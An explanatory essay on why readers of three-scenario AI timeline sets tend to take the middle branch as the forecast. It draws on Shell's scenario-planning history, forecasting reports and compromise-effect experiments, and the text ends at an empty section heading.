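# Why readers take the middle branch of a three-scenario AI timeline set as the forecast

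## Three-branch AI timeline sets and the habit of reading the middle as the forecast

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any job that people do at a computer. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to judge how soon they need new laws, safety methods or retrained staff. Because the estimates differ by decades, some authors write several scenarios instead of giving a single date. Commonly there are three, in which advanced AI comes soon, later or much later, and the authors tell readers that none is a prediction. Scenario planners have long complained that readers take the middle one as the prediction anyway.

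A forecast states what will happen or how probable it is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put the chance at 35 to 65 percent that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The AI Futures Project's milestone is, if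 anything, more demanding, yet its forecasters give it roughly even odds of arriving more than twenty years sooner.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, offered without the claim that it will happen. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, repeats the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's definition of a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causal processes and decision points. Planners require a scenario to be plausible, meaning that it can happen, but they don't require it to be likely. In *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century*, Davis (2002), then head of the scenario team at the oil company Shell, distinguished scenarios from projections, predictions and preferences. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2023), likewise calls them "neither predictions nor forecasts". Scenarios are mainly used to test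 plans. For example, a ministry with a plan for retraining office workers can suppose that a scenario comes true and look for where the plan would fail. A scenario with a 5 percent chance of coming true can be as useful for this as one with a 50 percent chance.

*Scenario forecasting*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, gives best, middle and worst cases as the usual set, and adds that each scenario may have a low probability. Writers on AI often sort scenarios by speed of progress. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for decision-makers last updated in August 2026, considers three projections of how fast AI will progress. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sorts five scenarios into three groups, according to whether AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, and treats the likelihood of each scenario as out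 of scope. Three is an attractive number because a single scenario looks like a prediction, and an early and a late scenario together leave out what a reader with moderate expectations had in mind. A third fills that gap with only one more scenario to write.

### An invented set: 2029, 2035 or 2050

Suppose a research institute publishes three scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI, which all three define as AI that can do any computer-based job as well as a skilled professional. It arrives in 2029 in one scenario, 2035 in another, and 2050 in the last. The institute gives no probabilities, and its preface includes the usual statement that scenarios are not predictions.

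Scenarios published together that differ in this way form a timeline set. Each scenario is a branch, and the year in which AI reaches the defined level is the branch's arrival date. The set is ordered because a reader can rank its branches on one dimension, here from early to late, and only an ordered set has a middle branch. Davis describes a sustainable development project whose members named their three scenarios Frog, Jazz and Geopolity. A reader can't tell from those names which scenario falls between the other two. In the invented set, the 2035 branch is clearly the middle one, but only by rank. It comes six years after the earliest date and fifteen before the latest, while the halfway point between 2029 and 2050 falls around the end of 2039.

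The year 2035 becomes a forecast only when someone attaches a probability to it, and forecasters do this in several ways. A forecaster's median is the date by which she gives AI even odds of arriving, which might be 2035. Her mode is the single year she considers most likely, which could be 2029 if she thinks the chances peak early and then decline over decades. A percentile is the date by which she gives AI a stated chance of arriving, so 2050 is her 80th percentile if she puts that chance at 80 percent. She can hold all of these views without contradiction. The institute attached no probabilities to its three stories, so readers cannot derive a median, mode or percentile from them.

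Newspapers have already confused the median with the mode. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves explosively during 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, considered 2027 the most likely year, though his median had by then moved to 2028. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The co-author suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That percentile measures speed, so it means there is roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. With dates ordered from earliest to latest, 2027 would be near the 20th percentile.

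When the AI Futures Project published new estimates some months later, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the year the group had earlier called most likely with an output of the new model run on median settings. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the two figures measure different things, but concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. The comparable figures are Kokotajlo's medians for human-level AI, which had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

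### Citing, believing and planning

The pull of the middle is the tendency of readers to treat the middle branch of an ordered set as the forecast because it is in the middle. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, by a consultant with 25 years' experience of building them, states this most bluntly: "Show three and people always pick the middle one." The consultant offers no figures, and "always" can hardly be right. Shell's planners came to a similar view from their own trials, according to a scenario-planning handbook excerpted on the website Business901. A reader who "picks" a branch may cite it as the authors' prediction, believe it himself, or plan only for it. An investigator would have to look for each of these behaviours in a different place.

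Citing is the easiest to observe. A journalist writes that the institute predicts advanced AI in 2035, or an official puts the same sentence in a briefing. The sentence is false no matter when advanced AI arrives, because the institute made no prediction. An investigator can collect everything written about the set and count how often writers say the institute predicted 2035, how often they say it predicted 2029 or 2050, and how often they report the whole range. Disclaimers do not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. The AI Futures Project says it stressed its uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*, but it still found articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implying that its members had been confident of 2027. That scenario had no middle branch, so the episode is evidence of careless citation in general and offers little evidence about the effect of a branch's position.

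Published writing is not reliable evidence of what readers believe, so an investigator has to ask them. A reader who names 2035, the middle branch's date, may have thought so before opening the document. Better evidence would come from asking people for their probabilities before and after reading, and from giving a second group only the 2029 and 2050 branches. If the first group's answers bunch around 2035 and the second group's do not, the middle branch has influenced readers, though the comparison would not show whether its position or its content was responsible. Asking for probabilities would also separate two kinds of reader who would both name 2035 if asked for a single year: those who have dropped the outer branches and put nearly all of their probability between 2033 and 2037, and those who have a median of 2035 but still give a sizeable chance to years on either side.

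Planning shows up in budgets, contracts and deadlines. A city might schedule its retraining programme to open in 2033, with no provision for starting sooner or postponing the spending. A useful test is to ask what the city would do differently if it learned that AI would arrive in 2029 or 2050. If its officials have no answer, they have planned only for the middle date, 2035. A plan can be built around one date and still allow for others. McKinsey advises companies to plan for the scenario that seems most likely and add clear contingencies in case another begins to emerge. How much the lack of contingencies matters depends on how the harm of being late compares with the harm of being early.

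People can cite a date, plan for it or believe it without doing all three. A reporter can cite 2035 without having any opinion about AI. An official who privately expects 2029 may plan for 2035 because her finance department accepts one date per project and the middle one is the easiest to defend. An engineer may believe in 2035 because of evidence unrelated to the scenario set. Proof of one behaviour is therefore weak evidence for another, and even a thousand articles citing 2035 would not establish that anyone had changed a budget.

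### Position, label and vividness

Readers may also settle on a branch because of its label rather than its position. Authors often call one branch, not necessarily the middle one, the baseline, meaning the reference case with which they compare the others. In climate work, the IPCC (2014) describes baseline scenarios as counterfactuals that show what emissions would be without further climate policy, and says they are not intended as predictions. To an outsider, "baseline" sounds like what will happen if nothing unusual occurs.

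RCP8.5, the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate scientists adopted around 2011, is a well-known case of a label affecting which scenario readers take as the forecast. Its creators attached no likelihood to it and placed it near the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, as Hausfather (2019) recounts in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*. They also described it in one paper as a high-emission "business as usual" scenario, and hundreds of later papers called it "business as usual" without the qualifier. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, write that many people came to portray it as the most likely outcome. A tendency to choose the middle scenario cannot explain this, because RCP8.5 was at the end of its set. The label was not the only cause, since RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways with no climate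 policy, and researchers who wanted a no-policy case had no other pathway to use.

Following a label can be sensible. McKinsey wants authors to make the most probable scenario the base case, and when they have done so, a reader can correctly treat it as their best guess. That reading is a mistake when the authors chose the reference case for some other purpose, such as measuring the effect of a policy.

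Vividness is another rival explanation. Journalists took *AI 2027* for a confident prediction even though it had neither a middle branch nor a baseline. Its detailed story and the year in its title are probably a good part of the reason, although there was no plainer version to compare it with. Practitioners want scenarios to be memorable, and McKinsey recommends catchy names of two to four words for that purpose. If one branch has such a name and a long story while the others get a page each, readers may well believe that branch, whatever its position in the set.

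The invented set can be used to separate these influences. Suppose the institute labels the 2050 branch "baseline" and expands the 2029 branch into a forty-page narrative with named characters. A reader guided by position will still take 2035 as the forecast, one guided by the label will take 2050, and one guided by the most detailed story will take 2029. If the institute instead gives the 2035 branch both the label and the most detailed story, all three readers will choose 2035, and their choice won't show which influence led them to it.

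Published sets also make it hard to tell why readers choose the middle branch, because it often differs from the others in content as well as position. In the grouping by the Government Office for Science, the middle trajectory is the one on which AI progress continues. A reader who adopts it may only be extending the present trend, whatever its place in the set. McKinsey reports a similar habit among managers, who tend to choose the scenarios just to either side of current reality and dismiss the outer ones because "they won't happen". A reader extending the trend would still choose that branch if it were placed at the end of the set, whereas a reader drawn to the middle would choose whichever branch replaced it there.

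## The warning in Shell's planning tradition

Royal Dutch/Shell brought scenarios into corporate planning around 1970, and the most specific warning against sets of three is attributed to the company's experience. But Pierre Wack, an economist who helped build Shell's first scenarios and directed its business environment division from 1971 to 1981, thought most scenarios were useless to managers, however many a set contained.

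Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives the example of two scenarios in which oil costs $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. He calls scenarios "first-generation" when they merely put numbers on an uncertainty that everyone can already see. A manager deciding whether to build a refinery already knows that the price could be high or low. She needs to know what would push it up or down, and which outcomes can't happen. A set in which AI arrives in 2029, 2035 or 2050 would be first-generation if its stories differed only in the date.

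### The sets of four and six

Wack came to this view after several attempts that disappointed him. In the first, at Shell's French company, planners considered whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep or relax the rules that limited Shell's share of its market. Combining these two uncertainties gave four scenarios, but the strategies that followed from them were "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting". Wack counted the set as first-generation, even though its four scenarios and two dimensions met the standards that later planners would recommend.

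In 1971 Shell's planners wrote four exploratory scenarios for the whole company. They took the first, which they called surprise-free, almost entirely from the existing planning system. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, which hurt economic growth and demand for oil. In the third, the economy grew at half the rate of the first, with protective tariffs and slower trade. In the fourth, coal and nuclear power replaced some oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but top managers could not base any decision on them.

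Wack writes that managers at many companies respond "So what!" at this point, and that their planners often conclude that managers can't deal with uncertainty. He rejected that explanation because Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what the drill would find. For those decisions, they could use geological theory and comparisons with similar rock structures. The scenarios gave them no comparable basis for judging whether a tripled tax take was likely or what might cause it.

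Shell's planners studied how much oil each producing country had and how much money it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than its government could spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices rather than higher output. No country had both large reserves and enough use for the revenue, so the planners expected producers to hold back oil as demand rose and came to see a disruption as close to inevitable.

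In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, which they considered more likely, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments, or nobody dealt with the problem. They wrote the B family, in which there was enough oil, to show managers how much would have to go right for the managers' usual expectations to hold. One B scenario needed ten years of low growth. In another, producers and consumers got by through concessions to each other. The planners nicknamed the last one "three miracles" because it needed large oil finds in every region at once, producers happy to run down their reserves, and no crisis that called for spare capacity.

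Top managers were impressed enough to adopt scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to informally warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The next level of managers seemed to appreciate the unusually long meetings. But some months later, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He later called six scenarios "far too many" and regretted not giving them proper names.

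Wack never describes managers taking a middle scenario as the forecast, but this is only weak evidence that they don't favor the middle, because a set of four or six scenarios has no single middle one. He does describe managers' attachment to the familiar. In his experience the surprise-free scenario rarely comes true, but he considers it essential because managers who can't find their own outlook in a set are likely to reject all of it. In the 1971 set, oil did worse in each of the other three scenarios, so a manager who clung to the surprise-free one was choosing an extreme.

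Getting managers to use scenarios at all remained difficult. According to a 2013 history in Harvard Business Review, Shell's leaders struggled for long stretches to see the value of the scenario work, and it was nearly shut down at least three times. The management magazine strategy+business suggests that better use of the scenarios might have saved Shell from some very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s. Managers who ignore every scenario and carry on as before may look as though they have adopted the one closest to business as usual.

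### Advice on how many scenarios to write

The explicit claim about three scenarios came later, in Ringland and Schwartz's *Scenario planning* (1998), which reports that Shell had experimented with sets of four, three and two, in a passage that Business901 reproduces. Four scenarios encouraged divergent thinking and helped create a vision. Three led people to expect that one of them was "the forecast". Two let planners develop very distinct worlds, which did not have to be good and bad or high and low. The passage contrasts this approach with the common practice of writing a baseline, a high case and a low case.

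According to this passage, readers of three scenarios expect *one* to be the forecast, but the passage doesn't specify the middle one. Readers of the Frog, Jazz and Geopolity scenarios, which have no middle, could each treat a different one as the forecast. The finding is therefore broader than McKinsey's remark that people always pick the middle one of three, and less useful for predicting which branch of a timeline set readers will adopt.

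Stratfor's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), a column by a specialist in the method, recommends two to five scenarios and calls four a good number. With three, the columnist warns, people may pick "the most moderate or most apparently plausible" and forget the other two. Only picking the most moderate requires the scenarios to be ordered. In a timeline set, either habit could lead to the middle branch, because a reader with no view of her own may well find a date between two extremes the most plausible.

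McKinsey's consultant also recommends at least four scenarios, arguing that four force people to discover which way they lean. He accepts two only when a single big factor dominates the situation. In the same article, he advises against scenarios that fall on a single spectrum, such as "very good", "good", "not so good" and "very bad". To avoid this, planners should use at least two variables that are independent of each other. He evidently regards the number of scenarios and their arrangement as separate problems, since his example of a bad spectrum has four scenarios.

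PBL, the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency, extends the warning to any odd number of scenarios, which it says may lead users to assume that the middle one is the most probable. This points towards using an even number, which the United Nations' climate panel has also chosen.

Sets of four scenarios are popular partly because of how they are built, apart from anything planners noticed about readers of three. In the procedure that the Stratfor columnist describes, a team lists 70 or 80 factors and outside forces, votes on which are most important and most uncertain, and takes the top two as the axes of a grid. Two axes with two ends each give four scenarios. Millett (2011) notes in *Thinking long-term* that consulting firms commonly produce at least four scenarios from the most important and uncertain drivers. Consultants who work this way will seldom see a client use three, so their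 preference for four is weak evidence about which number works better.

A grid of four scenarios can also contain a favourite. The Stratfor columnist recalls a set written in 1984 for one of Detroit's three big carmakers, with fuel prices on one axis and consumers' values on the other. One corner, with cheap fuel and fairly traditional buyers, was the future Detroit had been planning on for decades, which the columnist calls the "official future". The other scenarios still had some effect, as the client started to think harder about smaller cars and minivans.

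### Shell's own use of three

Shell kept publishing sets of three scenarios after its trials, which suggests it had not concluded that three were a mistake. Beck (1984) reports in *Debate Over Alternate Scenarios Replaces Forecasts At Shell U.K.* that managers at the company's British arm began by choosing the three scenarios they considered most likely, or however many they thought appropriate, and based their discussions on those. Managers who select scenarios for their likelihood have good reason to treat them as candidates for a forecast.

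In 2005 Shell published three global scenarios: Low Trust Globalization, Open Doors and Flags. In 2008 it released two energy scenarios. In Scramble, governments act slowly and countries turn to coal. In Blueprints, governments cooperate, and by 2040 at least a fifth of coal-burning plants can capture their carbon dioxide. By Millett's account, Shell's two principal scenarios are the extremes of a spectrum, and the real future is assumed to lie somewhere between them. A manager who has planned for both ends has supposedly covered everything in between. Ringland and Schwartz describe a pair of distinct worlds instead, but Millett's account shows a weakness in the advice to write two scenarios. If the 2035 branch were deleted from the invented timeline set, a reader who assumed that the truth lay between 2029 and 2050 could still settle on about 2040, a middle date that no author had written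 or defended.

Shell's published scenario sets don't include everything its managers used. Millett mentions an unpublished scenario called "Recession & Recovery" that influenced the company's decisions in 2009 and 2010.

Shell issued new long-term scenarios in February 2021, and Lauerman (2021) wrote in *Shell sees common trends in its transition scenarios* that the company had "reverted to three". The main driver was the economy in Waves, geopolitics in Islands and the environment in Sky 1.5. Lauerman approved, having used a similar approach at a Canadian energy research institute. When each scenario has a different driver, a set of three does not have to run from low to high.

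Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) reworks two existing scenarios, Archipelagos and Horizon, for a world that uses AI, and adds a third called Surge. In Archipelagos, worries about resources, borders and trade hold technology back. In Surge, AI raises productivity and sets off a new wave of economic growth. According to Wood's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025), governments in Surge set aside their concerns about hardware and data security because the economic benefits meet more immediate needs. Horizon starts from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and 1.5°C of warming at the end of the century, and works out what the world would have to do to reach it. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the same three scenarios.

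Shell (2025) describes Surge and Archipelagos as explorations of trends already under way, and Horizon as normative. The planners chose Horizon's end point because it was desirable, not because present trends lead there, and the scenario traces a route to it. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the three Shell expects.

A reader interested in one quantity can still rank the three scenarios. SAFETY4SEA's *Shell unveils 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) reports that Surge has the most positive economic outlook, which puts it at one end of a ranking by growth. It probably comes in the middle of a ranking by warming, where Horizon is the coolest. Shell (2026) presents Surge as a world in which warming could stay within 2°C by 2100, and Archipelagos as a warning, although a similar temperature is possible there too. An investor and a climate analyst could therefore disagree about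 which scenario is the middle one, but readers of a timeline set would agree because its scenarios are ordered by date.

### The number three or a single line

The planners' advice contains two separate claims: that readers of any three scenarios will look for a forecast among them, and that readers of scenarios arranged on a line will take the middle one. Shell's later sets of three suggest that its planners did not treat the first claim as a general rule. Those sets are compatible with the second claim, because the scenarios in the 2021 and 2025 sets have different drivers instead of being three levels of one variable.

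The claim about the number is also hard to defend by itself. A reader who wants a forecast can choose the most plausible of four scenarios as easily as the most plausible of three, and the Detroit carmaker had a favourite among four, so something would have to be special about three. People may have met so many sets of low, middle and high cases that they read any three scenarios that way. The Business901 blogger, who had always believed in "the power of three", has a standard outline that puts "most likely" between worst case and best case. A reader with that habit might look for a middle even among Waves, Islands and Sky 1.5. The habit is also often correct, since many authors do put their best guess in the middle. The Business901 blogger still considers three scenarios acceptable when the aim is to make a forecast and set the other scenarios around it.

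The claim about a line has a clearer logic, but it implies that adding a fourth branch will only partly help. Suppose the institute published branches for 2029, 2035, 2042 and 2050. No branch would be the middle one, so a reader would have to decide whether she leaned early or late, but she could still discard 2029 and 2050 as extremes and plan for something around 2038. To remove the line, the institute would have to make the branches also differ in some way that did not simply follow from their dates. A three-branch timeline set usually has both features planners object to, so the warning applies to it on either interpretation.

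### Experience and data

All of this advice rests on experience. The only figure on how readers behaved is Wack's estimate that at most a third of decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He does not explain how he arrived at it, and it covers only whether managers used the scenarios at all. Ringland and Schwartz write that Shell "experimented", which could mean a controlled comparison, but planners more probably tried different numbers of scenarios over the years and formed an impression. The passage does not give the number of managers or scenario sets involved. McKinsey's consultant presents his rules as personal convictions, and PBL says only that an odd number of scenarios "may" mislead.

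Experienced planners are still worth listening to, because they have watched many groups of managers handle scenarios and have heard managers ask which one to believe. But they are more likely to remember a manager who asked that question than one who quietly took the whole range into account. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a tradition and several of them may be repeating one early impression. McKinsey's consultant calls Shell the pioneer of scenario planning, and the Stratfor columnist uses Shell's work on the 1986 fall in oil prices as an example.

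Shell's changes in the number of scenarios cannot settle the matter either, because its sets of two, three, four and six had different subjects and readers, and some were decades apart. The four scenarios of 1971 presented managers with raw uncertainties, while the six of 1972 followed a detailed study of the oil producers. If managers treated those two sets differently, the research behind the second set is at least as good an explanation as the two extra scenarios.

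## Experiments on why people choose a middle option

Planners' recollections can't establish why readers might settle on a middle scenario or how many do. Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied middle options in controlled experiments since the 1980s, mostly with consumer goods. They propose several causes, and a reader of the invented set of 2029, 2035 and 2050 would behave in different ways depending on the cause.

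### Cameras, calculators and batteries

The compromise effect is the finding that people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one of a set. Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992) demonstrated it with pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue. One group of 106 people chose between a camera at $169.99 and a better one at $239.99, and split evenly. Another group of 115 could also choose a top model at $469.99. In that group, 22 percent chose the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

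Adding the top model cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half, although the top model might have been expected to take most of its buyers from the $239.99 camera, its closest rival. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the proportion taking the $239.99 one rose from 50 to 72 percent.

To test whether the top model simply taught people what cameras cost, making $239.99 look moderate, Simonson and Tversky showed everyone five cameras, including these three, before they chose from two or three. The result was the same. Their explanation is that people compare the options with one another and give more weight to disadvantages than to advantages of the same size. The cheapest camera is much worse than the top model, which costs much more, while the middle one has only small disadvantages against either.

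Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had explained the effect differently. He argued that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify because it combines some of each quality. He tested this on 372 students. In one task, each student chose from three neighbouring calculators in a line of five, where models with more functions were also more likely to need repair. Students chose the 16-function calculator 26 percent of the time when it was the simplest of the three and 48 percent of the time when it was in the middle. Across eleven such comparisons in five product categories, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

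These effects are large, but they fall well short of McKinsey's claim that people always pick the middle one of three. The middle calculator's share ranged from 40 to 48 percent across the three sets, so most students chose one of the others. If the three calculators in a set had been equally attractive, the middle one would have had about 33 percent.

Simonson also found that an option nobody can choose can still make another option the middle one. Students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent chance. They also read about a third battery, which they were told was unavailable. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, the 12-hour battery was in the middle and 66 percent took it. When the third battery lasted 16 hours with a 6 percent chance of corrosion, the 12-hour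 battery was at one end of the range and 40 percent took it. By analogy, a reader who dismisses the 2050 branch as absurd might still find 2035 more moderate because 2050 is on the page.

A middle option sometimes draws people mainly from one end. Simonson and Tversky offered people cassette players at $39.99, $64.99 and $149.99. When only two were on offer, 45 percent chose the cheapest over the middle one, and 51 percent chose it over the most expensive. When all three were on offer, 9 percent chose the cheapest, 48 percent the middle one and 43 percent the most expensive. Dental insurance, binoculars and personal computers produced a similar pattern, with a middle option moving people away from the cheap end and towards the expensive one. Simonson and Tversky tentatively suggest that buyers treat quality as the goal and price as a means to it, so they avoid the lowest quality more than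 the highest price.

### The item in the centre of the display

The middle option on a scale is often also in the middle of the page or shelf, and location has its own effect on choice. *People prefer the middle option* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which Paul Rodway and his colleagues gave 100 participants 17 questions, each with five pictures of the same kind of item. The researchers found further evidence of a preference for the central picture. The pictures did not need to be ordered by price or size for one of them to be in the centre.

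In five studies reported in *Position-based beliefs*, Valenzuela and Raghubir (2009) found that consumers believe the central item in a display is the most popular, and choose it more often for that reason. The preference for the central item grew stronger when participants had to consider what others would like. It weakened when the layout gave no useful information about the products, and when participants had their own tastes in mind.

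The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar result from a study of how people choose between internship candidates. Participants who knew that several candidates had similar abilities still tended to choose the one in the middle of a group photograph, but only if they agreed that important people sit in the middle of the table.

Attention is the main rival explanation. Atalay, Bodur and Rasolofoarison (2012), in *Shining in the center*, tracked people's eyes and found that they looked first at the central brand, then looked at it more and more just before deciding. Only the late increase, not the first look, was related to choice. This doesn't quite settle the disagreement with Valenzuela and Raghubir, because people may look longer at a product they already believe is popular.

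The institute could separate location from rank by printing its branches in the order 2035, 2050, 2029. A reader drawn to the centre of the page would then choose 2050, while one drawn to the middle of the scale would still choose 2035. Location probably matters more on a slide or in a table, where readers see all three branches at once, than in a long document read page by page.

### Probabilities inside a range

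Some readers may ignore the separate stories and remember only that AI will arrive between 2029 and 2050. Their forecast then depends on how they spread probability over those years. They could treat every year as equally likely or imagine a normal distribution that peaks in the middle.

*At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how the public interprets ranges in forecasts. People's interpretations differed a great deal. Participants who were better with numbers were more likely to imagine a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and adding a best estimate to the range made that interpretation more common. A timeline set has no stated best estimate, but a reader may well treat its middle branch as one.

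Results from other work are more mixed. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* also reports that people interpret ranges in weather forecasts as roughly bell-shaped. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, however, more numerate participants were more likely to infer a roughly flat distribution. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people's prior opinions affected how they interpreted a range for global warming. People who accepted climate change more readily tended to see either a bell shape or a distribution weighted towards higher temperatures, while more doubtful people tended to see a flat distribution or one weighted towards lower temperatures.

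The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites several studies in which people focused on one end of a range. EFSA thinks this probably comes more from value judgements, such as a wish to be cautious, than from misunderstanding. Similarly, a reader worried about AI might focus on 2029 because ignoring that date would do the most harm.

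The clearest numbers come from *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), in which 379 people bid in an auction against a computer. In most versions, the computer picked a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and participants had to answer questions about these odds correctly before they could continue. They then divided 100 percentage points among five equal parts of the computer's range and were paid for accuracy. The correct answer was 20 for each part, but on average they gave 14 to the lowest, 23 to the next, 28 to the middle, 21 to the fourth and 14 to the highest.

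About 27 percent of participants gave the correct answer, and just over half gave an answer that peaked somewhere between the ends. Participants who had made mistakes on the preliminary questions were not significantly more likely to give a peaked answer of this kind than those who had made none. Participants who put more probability on high bids by the computer also tended to bid higher themselves, which suggests that many of them believed what they reported. The odd number of parts, with an obvious middle one, may have contributed to the peak. But Crosetto and colleagues cite a similar experiment by other researchers that used 20 parts, and average beliefs peaked near the centre there too.

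This experiment is closer to the case of AI dates than the camera experiments are, because its participants were stating beliefs about a fact. If a reader treated the years from 2029 to 2050 in the same way, each fifth of the range would cover about four years. She would put 28 percent on the middle fifth, roughly 2037 to 2041, and 23 percent on the fifth that contains 2035. A reader who thinks about the whole range should therefore favour a date near 2040, whereas one who picks the middle of the three branches should favour 2035. The two would agree only if the institute had put its middle branch halfway between the others. Even then, the first reader would still put 14 percent on each of the lowest and highest fifths, as the participants did.

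### The author's best guess, or a third for each branch

A reader may also assume that the institute began with its best guess, 2035, and then added one earlier and one later date to show the uncertainty. Valenzuela and Raghubir's shoppers reasoned similarly from their beliefs about how shopkeepers arrange a display.

Valenzuela, Raghubir and Mitakakis (2013) found in *Shelf space schemas* that consumers expect popular products on the middle shelves, expensive ones at the top and promoted ones at the ends of a display. When the researchers examined four product categories in eight stores, the layouts contradicted the belief about the middle. Readers who assume that scenario authors put their forecast in the middle are right more often than these shoppers were.

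The shopping studies show only that people make this kind of inference from position. To test it on forecasts, an experimenter could tell one group that experts had chosen the dates 2029, 2035 and 2050, and another that a computer had picked them at random. If the second group moved towards 2035 as much as the first, inference about the author could not be the main cause. If only the first group moved, readers would be responding to what they took to be expert opinion, which is reasonable when they know little about the subject themselves.

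Research on probability judgements suggests instead that readers will lean towards giving each of the three branches a probability of one third. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when people assign probabilities to a list of possible events, their answers drift towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen think people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

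The wording of a question can affect which possibilities a person has in mind. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work on this bias, uses the example of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, hotter or not hotter, starts from a probability of one half, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other six days starts from one seventh. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same bias in two studies, even though participants could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

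A reader could give the middle branch as her forecast even if she thinks all three branches are equally likely. Suppose the institute's reader gives one third each to 2029, 2035 and 2050, and someone asks her for a single date. Her average date is 2038, but she could answer "2035" because that is her median, the date at which the cumulative probability passes one half.

In Crosetto and colleagues' experiment, which also bears on this conflict, equal shares were both the natural starting point and the correct answer, yet on average people still moved probability to the middle. However, the parts of their range had an order and an obvious centre. Three long stories about AI may feel more like separate events, and readers could then be more inclined to give each one a third. A reader of the invented set could plausibly show some of both tendencies.

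### From products to dates

Choosing a camera differs from estimating a date because the choice can't be factually wrong. The buyer must also weigh price against quality, and Simonson and Tversky's explanation relies on this tradeoff, since the middle camera offers some of both advantages. The year 2035 doesn't combine the merits of 2029 and 2050 in this way, so a dislike of large disadvantages gives little reason to believe in it. Chernev's *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) adds that how extreme a product seems also depends on how its scores on different attributes compare with one another, a comparison that isn't possible for a date alone because it has only one attribute.

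Simonson's justification account applies more easily. He notes that the middle option is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what her evaluators prefer, because it has the smallest maximum error. An official who must name one of the three dates, and thinks any could prove right, risks being up to 15 years off if she names 2035 and up to 21 if she names 2029 or 2050. This would explain why she cites 2035 in a briefing.

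Evidence is mixed on whether an audience strengthens the effect. In a pilot study with 147 students, Simonson found a significantly stronger compromise effect among students who expected the class to evaluate their choices. In the study with 372 students, the same expectation added only 2.6 percentage points on average, which was not significant.

Plans, unlike beliefs, involve the kind of trade-offs that buyers face. A city that prepares its workforce for AI in 2029 pays a lot now but is protected if AI arrives early. Preparing for 2050 costs little now but leaves workers exposed if it does. A plan for 2035 falls in between on both cost and protection, as the $239.99 camera did on price and quality. The product experiments are therefore better evidence about planning than about belief. They also suggest an exception. Officials who see protection as the goal and money as only a means may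 behave like the buyers of cassette players. A middle plan could then make the cheapest plan look unacceptable without taking many supporters from the most ambitious one.

Bias is also harder to tell from learning when the options are dates. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, define the compromise effect by comparing two sets of three options that have two in common, so that one option is in the middle of one set and at the end of the other. An experimenter could give one group branches for 2029, 2035 and 2050, and another group branches for 2035, 2050 and 2070. If fewer people in the second group favoured 2035, that would match the definition. But the second group might also have reasoned that an institute willing to write about 2070 must know of obstacles to AI that they had not considered. Simonson and Tversky could rule out such learning by showing everybody all the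 cameras first. With scenarios, the experimenter would have to convince readers that the choice of dates carried no information.

### Experiments with scenarios

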